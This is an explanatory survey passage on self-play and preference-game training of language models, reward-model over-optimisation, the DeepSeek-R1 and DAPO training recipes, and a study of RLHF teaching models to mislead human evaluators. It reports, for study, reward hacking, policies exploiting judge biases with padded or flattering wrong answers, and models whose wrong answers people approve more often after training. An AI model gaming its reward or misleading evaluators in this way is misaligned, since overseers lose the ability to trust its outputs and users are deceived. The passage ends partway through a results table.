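In the basic policy gradient, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen move leaves the average update unchanged. A poor baseline only makes individual updates noisier, so training may need more games to show which moves are better. Liu and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to reduce this noise. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which adopts role-specific baselines for other language games, argues that a global baseline biases the updates, but that claim doesn't hold for the basic policy gradient.

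Without the baselines, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it gave little more than a move such as "bet". Liu and colleagues call this thinking collapse. They date it to after 200 steps in their introduction, but to within the first 100 in their discussion of the experiment. Around step 150, the model's score on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, its reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score on general reasoning rose from 40% to 47%.

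Liu and colleagues attribute this state to noisy policy updates, which is plausible, but the experiment does not test this separately. They also trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in the reward kept the model close to its original way of writing. A suitable penalty might have slowed the collapse even without the baselines.

### Results beyond the games

Liu and colleagues trained for 400 steps of 128 samples each, about 51,000 in total. That is far fewer than AlphaZero's millions of games, but the language models had already learned a great deal in pretraining. A run with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, took about 25 hours on eight GPUs. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. None of the training games contained questions from the benchmarks.

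| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 34.0 |
| Imitation of 25,000 expert games | 39.7 |
| Imitation of 52,000 expert games | 39.7 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Kuhn poker in self-play | 43.4 |
| All three games in self-play | 44.5 |
| Mathematics problems with answer checking (RLVR) | 46.0 |

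The expert games were games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and doubling their number did not improve results. Self-play on all three games still scored about five points higher than imitation when the team repeated training with three random seeds. It did not outperform direct training on mathematics, which needed no opponent but required problems with known answers. Training first on mathematics and then on the games gave the best score, 47.9.

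The failure of training against fixed opponents is more surprising. The model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5%, yet finished slightly below its starting score on the reasoning benchmarks. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned to exploit one opponent's habits, while self-play kept changing the challenge. Another possible reason is that a model that loses every game gets the same reward each time, so the results don't show which moves were better. Evenly matched players split their wins, so each result carries close to one bit of information, the maximum for a win-or-loss outcome. Controlled tests of competition would have to separate these two advantages of self-play.

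It is also unclear how much of the benchmark gain came from better reasoning. The untrained model's games lasted only 1.7 moves on average, which is too short for a mix of these three games played properly, so many probably ended with an invalid move. Some early progress may have come from learning to follow instructions and give answers in the required form. Models that had already had such training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose by 2.0 points and a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model by 1.4. But training against fixed opponents used the same format and did not improve benchmark scores, so learning the format cannot explain the whole gain.

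Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits that might have carried over from poker to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the model's written reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected value in 78% of the games but 28% of the solutions, as one would expect if most mathematics problems don't call for it. These figures are consistent with transfer, but they do not prove that the habits in poker caused those in mathematics.

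The games are very simple, and Liu and colleagues found that improvement levelled off with longer training. Later projects try to expand the supply of training environments automatically. *GameSmith* (2026) uses generated games, and *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a model write its own training environments as code.

### Measuring progress without a fixed opponent

In ordinary training, a rising reward usually means that the policy is improving at whatever the reward measures, but in self-play the win rate can stay near 50% while the policy improves. Two identical players who take each role equally often will split the results evenly at any skill level. SPIRAL's win rate against its own copy from 16 steps earlier was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Against an outside opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, its average win rate over the three training games rose from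 18% to 47%.

Researchers therefore save versions of the policy, known as checkpoints, and play them against older checkpoints and outside programs. They often summarise the results as Elo ratings. The formula, in the form that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) uses for AlphaZero's successor MuZero, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)),

where a and b are the two ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, with one Bradley–Terry point worth about 174 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 327 points above AlphaGo Master's, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games. It won 89 in their match, although that match allowed more time for each move.

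Only the differences between ratings matter, as with Bradley–Terry scores. Ratings from self-play alone are therefore relative to the pool of checkpoints, as *Impartial Games* (2022) points out. Silver and colleagues connected their ratings to an outside standard by including Stockfish, Elmo or AlphaGo Lee in their tournaments and fixing those programs' ratings at published values.

Adding up the gains between successive checkpoints is less reliable. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, so 50 promotions at that margin would appear to add 1,750. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) notes that ratings from promotion matches alone are too high, because a checkpoint wins promotion partly through luck and the lucky games count towards its rating. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) found the reverse problem in a small version of Connect Four, where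 the rating fell during training while the network's predictions improved. A final tournament in which every model plays every other gives a better comparison, but comes too late to guide training.

Elo ratings, like the Bradley–Terry model, cannot represent cycles. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one checkpoint always plays rock, the next always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new checkpoint beats the one before it every time, but after three apparent improvements the policy is back where it began.

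A table of results between all checkpoints can reveal such cycles. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains players in simulated badminton, uses one to check whether a policy that beats recent opponents still loses to an older style. Even with 200 rallies per pairing, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about seven percentage points. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) also notes that the number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of checkpoints. Comparing 100 checkpoints takes 4,950 pairings.

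Tests against outside opponents also need enough games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rated late checkpoints in matches of 100 games against Stockfish. Between the first and last of these checkpoints, the rating rose by 16 points when the program searched 64 times per move and fell by 52 when it searched 400 times. The uncertainty in each rating is around 30 points, so neither change is clear evidence of progress or decline.

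The best way to measure a player's strength would be to test it against an opponent that never makes a mistake. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* uses such an opponent for Hex on boards up to nine by nine, and gives perfect play an Elo rating of zero. No perfect player exists for full-size Go or chess, so even a program with a superhuman rating may have a weakness that none of its opponents has found.

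## Preference training written as a game

Self-play needs a result for every contest, but that result can come from a judge instead of the rules of a game. Several research groups have built training methods in which two policies, usually two copies of one language model, answer the same prompt and a preference model determines the winner. A preference model takes both answers as input and estimates how likely a judge is to prefer the first, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately.

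### The payoff and its equilibrium

Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers answer y to answer y′ for a given prompt. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, then

P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1.

The payoff of policy π against policy π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the probability that π's answer is preferred to π′'s, averaged over prompts and the two policies' answers. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1 (for example, 0.7 and 0.3), so the game is constant-sum, and subtracting ½ from each payoff makes it zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same answers and neither moves first.

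The Nash equilibrium of this game is the policy

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)],

which makes the worst result against any opponent as good as possible. A policy scores exactly ½ against its own copy, so no policy can guarantee more than that. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee ½, although it may have to choose among several answers at random. Whatever the opponent does, the judge will prefer the equilibrium policy's answers at least half the time.

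### Why a single score can choose differently

Suppose judges prefer answer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. If the training data contain each pair equally often, B wins 74% of its comparisons on average, A wins 51%, and C wins 25%.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces these average win rates. It need not reproduce the result for each pair. In this example the fitted score of B is 0.69 above that of A, and the score of C is 0.78 below it, which gives the following predictions:

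| Comparison | Judges | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 49% | 67% |
| A preferred to C | 51% | 69% |
| B preferred to C | 99% | 81% |

A policy that maximises the score always answers B. The equilibrium policy always answers A, because A narrowly beats both alternatives, so any policy that sometimes gives another answer loses to it slightly more than half the time.

It isn't obvious which choice is better. Judges barely distinguish A from B, so choosing B does little harm. But B's high score comes entirely from beating C, which doesn't matter if the policy would never answer C. The score also depends on how often C appears in the data. If each pair consists of two independent draws and C makes up less than about 2% of the draws, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first. An ideal preference model would give the same three probabilities however often C appeared, although a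 real one is less accurate where it has few training examples.

Maximizing the average score and winning comparisons can favor different policies, even when Bradley–Terry scores fit the judges perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers that score 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose a restriction forces the policy to give the worst answer twice as often as the best. A mixture of those two averages 0.73, above the middle answer's 0.69, yet judges prefer the middle answer to the mixture 50.5% of the time. The best answer's high score raises the average a lot, but its chance of winning a comparison can't exceed 100%. A KL penalty restricts the policy less strictly, but it can produce the same disagreement.

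### Preference cycles

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each answer loses to one of the others in two thirds of comparisons. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, and no opponent can then win more than half the comparisons.

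If 40% of judges hold the first ranking and 30% hold each of the others, the average win rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry score always answers A, so it loses to C 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy answers A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. C has the lowest average win rate but gets as large a share as A because it beats A.

This kind of solution can leave a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. In the earlier example of blunt and gentle advice, the majority's choice wins every contest, so the equilibrium policy gives everyone blunt advice, just as maximising a single score did. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this never happens, which is true of the cycle above but not in general.

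Cycles can also occur when an exact rule decides the winner. Rock-paper-scissors is one example, and Munos and colleagues describe another in which the higher number wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. Here the cycle exists only among the three policies, and a policy free to choose any of the numbers would always pick 9.

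### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model on 92,820 comparisons. At its best, the preference model matched human judgments on about 78% of test comparisons, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

At each training step the current policy π writes one summary, y, and an opponent writes another, y′. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model μ, with probabilities proportional to

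π(y)^(1−β) × μ(y)^β.

Setting β to 0 gives pure self-play, and setting it to 1 gives a fixed opponent. The preference model then compares the two summaries, and the policy moves in the direction

∇ ln π(y) × [P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ ln(π(y)/μ(y))].

If the preference model gives y an 80% chance of winning, the first two terms come to +0.3, which makes y more likely. At 30%, they come to −0.2. The last term is a KL penalty with weight τ. The baseline is ½, the win probability of any answer against itself, so this game does not need the separate baselines that SPIRAL kept for first and second players.

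The theory covers a simplified algorithm, Nash-MD, which stores a separate probability for every answer. After T updates, the KL divergence between its policy and the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). This guarantee applies to the last policy, whereas many older results cover only the average of all the policies. Using that average would mean storing and running a large number of language models. But the bound is loose, since with τ at 0.008, as in the experiment, it is still 12.5 after 10,000 updates.

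Munos and colleagues used a larger model, PaLM 2, to judge 2,000 comparisons between each pair of trained policies. The best of six blends, with β at 0.125, beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time and pure self-play 59.2% of the time. Pure self-play won 48.9% of its comparisons with RLHF, a tie given the uncertainty of 2.3 percentage points. A policy trained only against the fixed reference model beat that model 94.3% of the time but won 14.8% of its comparisons with RLHF. One-sided results may have given this policy too little information to learn from, as with SPIRAL's fixed opponents.

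The researchers do not present these results as proof that their method is better. The RLHF policy learned from a different kind of judge, and they did not tune every method fully. The results also contain one apparent cycle, in which RLHF beats pure self-play, self-play beats a policy with averaged weights, and that policy beats RLHF. Each margin is about one point, so chance could easily explain the cycle.

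### One player instead of two

Swamy and colleagues call the equilibrium a minimax winner, a term from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. They prove that finding it takes only one learner. If two identical policies train against each other with the same learning rule, they face identical opponents and receive the same feedback, so they make the same updates and remain identical. A single policy can therefore train against itself instead.

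Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) sets the reward for an attempt to its win rate against other attempts by the current policy. In practice, it keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts, compares each new attempt with those in the queue, and passes the win rate to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A language model would have to generate several answers to every prompt, because comparing answers to different prompts makes little sense.

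The guarantee depends on regret, which is how much less reward the learner has earned than the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the total regret after T rounds is R, the average of all the policies is within 2R/T of a minimax winner. For standard algorithms, R grows roughly as √T, so the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√T. When one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the gap shrinks faster, roughly as 1/T.

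Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, and left language models for later work. In a choice between three options with cyclic preferences, SPO found almost exactly the right mixture, while training with a reward model usually settled on a single option. In another test, a four-legged robot moved around a circle, and each finishing position lost to any position in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. The robot's finishing position kept shifting round the circle as training continued. Its average behaviour matched the equilibrium, but a policy that finished slightly further round could beat any single policy from the training run. When the researchers flipped some verdicts at random, SPO did noticeably worse than a reward model on some tasks. Fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise, a step SPO lacked.

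### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently developed a similar method for language models, known as SPPO. For each prompt the current policy writes five answers. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them with one another, which gives each answer a win rate w. In theory, the new probability of an answer should be proportional to its old probability times e^(ηw), where η controls the size of the step. SPPO approximates this by minimising

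[ln(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) − η(w − ½)]².

An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its old probability. If η is 1, an answer that wins 70% should become 22% more likely. The experiments used an η of 1,000, according to *Self-Play Probabilistic Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper. The target for the answer that wins 70% is then e^200 times its old probability. Training can move towards that target but can't reach it. The earlier version also explains that PairRM, the judge, can represent cycles because its verdicts need not fit a single ranking.

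Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy over T rounds approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T if training solves each round's problem exactly. Their experiment ran for only three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each and used the last policy instead of the average, so the proof is weak evidence that this policy is close to the equilibrium.

Wu and colleagues evaluated SPPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's own. SPPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Mistral-7B from 17.1% to 28.5%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 22.9% to 38.8%. When they applied DPO to Mistral-7B for three rounds, the win rate peaked at 24.2%. SPPO also made Mistral's answers 29% longer on average.

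The gains were much smaller on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests with known answers. Mistral's average there rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two rounds, then fell to 66.4 after the third. Llama's average rose from 68.4 to 70.3. SPPO evidently made the answers more appealing to another LLM judge but had less effect on how often they were correct.

### Extragradient, multiplayer and Elo variants

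Simple self-play updates can circle an equilibrium, as the robot did. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) reduces this problem by looking one step ahead. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that mostly plays rock would ordinarily shift towards paper. EGPO makes that shift only as a trial and finds which moves do well against the trial policy, such as scissors. It then returns to the original policy and uses this information to make the real update.

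In theory, each update multiplies the latest policy's distance from the equilibrium of the penalised game by a constant factor, 1 − ητ, where η is the learning rate, until noise in the verdicts prevents further progress. The proof requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible answers. A language model can write so many answers that the guaranteed progress per update is negligible.

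In the experiment, the best EGPO policy beat the reference model 77.4% of the time on prompts about safety, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD. EGPO policies also won 53% to 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. The same two-billion-parameter preference model judged responses in both training and the final evaluation, so these results measure how well each method scored with that model and don't test whether people would agree with its judgments.

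Zhou and colleagues also report non-transitive preferences. A rival method called MPO narrowly beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons but had a slightly lower win rate against the reference model. MPO, Nash-MD and the reference model can still be ranked consistently from best to worst, so these results don't form a cycle.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a single opponent gives too narrow a picture of people's preferences. Their policy faces a group of opponents, which can include its own earlier versions, and learns from its average win rate against them. That average equals the win rate against a single opponent that picks a group member at random, so this part of the method resembles a two-player game against a more varied opponent. The average policy again approaches an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T if all players share one judge.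 The version with several judges has no such guarantee, although the researchers report better results than earlier game-based methods on instruction-following tests.

Elo-Evolve (2026) uses Elo ratings to choose opponents for the policy from a pool of models. SPARTA (2025) also changes who decides the winner. Two models answer a prompt, other models in the group judge the answers, and models that win more contests gain more weight as judges. This weighting assumes that a model that writes good answers is also good at recognising them. If the whole group favours a style, the models that write in that style will win and then gain more weight in later verdicts.

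### SPIN

A method can be called self-play without having a real contest. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which starts from a set of prompts with model answers written in advance. The previous version of the policy answers each prompt again. Training then treats the answer from the dataset as the winner and the policy's own answer as the loser, using a loss much like that of DPO:

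ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = λ ln[π_new(y)/π_old(y)] − λ ln[π_new(y′)/π_old(y′)].

Here y is the dataset answer, y′ is the policy's answer, and λ is a constant. The loss falls as the new policy makes y more likely and y′ less likely. No judge compares the two answers, so y′ counts as the loser even if it is better.

The process stops improving the policy once the policy's answers have the same distribution as the dataset. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits performance. AlphaZero had no comparable limit, because its own winning play could set a higher standard for the next round.

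SPIN still makes good use of existing data. It raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 58.1 to 63.2, although the model had already trained on the same dataset. More epochs of ordinary imitation added less than one point. The winning answers in this experiment came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so in effect the policy learned to imitate a stronger model, although Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human.

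### The judge's errors become part of the game

In a preference game, the judge's preferences determine the winner, so equilibrium play is the best play for those preferences, including any errors in them. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules define winning, and there is no further standard by which a checkmate could be a mistake.

In the earlier example of random and systematic error, a preference for longer answers gave the padded answer 55% of the votes, although most careful judges would have preferred the concise one. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the padded answer, because even a small majority makes it the better choice on average.

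A strong enough KL penalty softens this. In the penalised game, the equilibrium probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(w/τ), where w is its win rate against the equilibrium policy. The padded answer's win rate is 0.05 higher than the concise answer's, whatever mixture the opponent uses. If the reference model gives both equally often, the odds of padding are e^(0.05/τ) to 1. With τ at 0.05, the policy pads 73% of its answers. With τ at 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used, it pads 99.8%.

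A better algorithm would reach this equilibrium faster, and the equilibrium's exploitability would correctly be measured as zero, since no other policy could win this judge's vote more often. A stronger opponent couldn't correct the mistake by giving concise answers, because the judge would usually vote against them. In a debate, the opponent could at least point out the padding before the judge decides.

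## What happens when a judged signal is optimised hard

Over-optimisation in ordinary RLHF shows that training can exploit a judge's errors even without an opponent. At first, raising the reward model's score usually improves the answers, because the model ranks most ordinary answers sensibly. As training continues, the policy writes more answers that the reward model overrates, and quality levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers often connect this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

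### Finding the peak

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because it takes many verdicts at many points in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, which had six billion parameters and was built for InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

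They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. They measured each method's distance from the original policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from 5.9 at n = 1,000 to 10.0 at n = 60,000.

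The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a reflects the early benefit of optimisation and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero, where answers are no better than before optimisation, at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

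Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. The second formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. However, the researchers settled on the first formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

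Random error in the reward model could not have produced the fall by itself, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then each extra point of score brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, quality rises half as fast as the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. They saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

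The gold judge is also the experiment's main limitation. Its labels are correct by definition, so the experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the labels it learned from. With human judges, the labels can also depart from what people want, so over-optimisation may start earlier than it does in these curves.

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the pattern is remarkably consistent across training methods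 and model sizes. With DPO and similar methods, it can appear before the policy has gone through its training data once.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model of the problem. They prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

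σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed in training, σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term inside the brackets sets the limit. If K is smaller, extra comparisons don't raise the limit. If there are too few comparisons, moving the policy further can't increase the achievable gain, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors.

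The limit holds no matter how the reward model is fitted. It implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. An exact rule would remove the second term.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each one to pick from up to 8,192 answers to a prompt, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. When the labels had no noise, the highest gold score followed the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by only 40%.

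The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root (0.990 against 0.992), whereas a straight line in M reached only 0.571. The trend also held with noisy labels, when about a third of them differed from the gold judge's real preference. But the experiment involved selecting from ready-made answers, not training a policy, and its gold judge was again a model.

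### What a KL penalty allows

The KL penalty is the usual restraint on over-optimisation. With a penalty of weight β (written τ in the preference games), training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))], summed over all answers y,

where r(y) is the score of answer y, π(y) its probability under the new policy and π₀(y) its probability under the reference model.

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another must bring no benefit. Raising π(y) slightly changes the sum at the rate

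r(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β,

so this rate must be the same for every answer. Solving for the probability gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same form as the equilibrium of the penalised preference game, with a score in place of the win rate.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 90% of the time and a flattering wrong one 10% of the time. The reward model mistakenly scores the correct answer 1 and the wrong one 2. The odds of the wrong answer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by e^(1/β). An exact verdict of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one would divide the odds by e^(1/β).

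| Weight of the KL penalty | Wrong answers with the mistaken reward model | Wrong answers with an exact verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 3.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 1.5% |
| β = 0.2 | 94% | 0.07% |

Weakening the penalty helps when the reward model is accurate and does great harm when it is mistaken. The penalty does not depend on which answers are correct, so it limits good changes as much as bad ones. With a mistaken reward model, the share of wrong answers never fell below its starting value of 10%.

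To reproduce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw, the example needs a poor answer that training can usefully replace. Suppose the reference model gives a vague answer 50% of the time, a correct one 49% and a flattering wrong one 1%, with scores of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The policy is correct 70% of the time at β = 1 and 78% at β = 0.5, but only 25% at β = 0.2, where it usually gives the flattering answer. The average score rises throughout, from 0.51 before training to 0.78, 1.01 and 1.75, so choosing by score alone would select the policy that is correct least often.

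In their reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence worked much like stopping training early. Policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold score with or without the penalty. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at that divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

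### DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO

Two widely known training recipes from 2025 show how developers responded. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first, R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps using only verifiers that checked whether its answers were correct and properly formatted. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

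The team used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take substantial computing resources and complicate the pipeline.

R1, the finished assistant, also had to write well and answer general questions, which no rule could score. For these tasks, the team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. The helpfulness preferences came from an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average difference. The chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset, to reduce bias towards long answers. The team trained a separate safety model on answers labelled safe or unsafe.

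Even with these precautions, Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, explaining that more steps with this signal may lead to reward hacking. They show a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern using the gold judge instead of an outside test.

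The second stage as a whole raised R1's results on two tests judged by GPT-4-Turbo: its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Accuracy on AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, although the Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. The stage combined rule-based and preference rewards, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the last 400 steps. Still, brief training on a judged signal may accompany large gains in judged scores without the damage seen in the longer run.

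R1's training used a very small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 in the first stage, and the second stage retained most of the first stage's settings. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its original starting point. In the formula above, a weight of 0.001 would multiply the odds of an answer with a one-point higher reward by e^1000. This comparison is loose because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers. Still, the short duration of the preference phase probably limited over-optimisation more than the penalty did.

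*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from the original model, whereas RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without doing so. This argument depends on how much the policy needs to change, not on whether the verdict is exact.

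Another reason the paper gives for using answer checking is that reward models usually suffer from reward hacking. Its rule gives +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise. To avoid mistakes in reading complicated formulas, the team rewrote the questions so every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

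DAPO reached 50% on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's method on the same model, and took half as many training steps. The reported comparisons do not isolate the effect of removing the penalty. DAPO also still limits how much each update can change a token's probability, but not how far the model can move from the reference model in total.

If the verdict is sound, heavy optimisation should be safe and even desirable under the KL formula, because wrong answers keep getting rarer. R1-Zero's long training run is consistent with this.

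### When the human judge is misled

A policy that exploits quirks in a reward model may produce answers that any person would reject. The consequences are worse if it produces flawed answers that people like. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard training could cause this without anyone intending it.

The analysis uses three rewards. The oracle reward is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that person's verdict, and the only one of the three that the policy receives during RLHF. The concern is that training will raise the human and training rewards but not the oracle reward.

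In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people working without time limits had established the correct answers. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

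The second task was to write Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem, 34 on average. There were too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs and based the training reward on that. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

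The policies were small, with seven billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF. The study used 250 questions per task and took 150 hours of human work.

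RLHF made people approve the models' answers more often in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, calculated only on questions that the models answered wrongly both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
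| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
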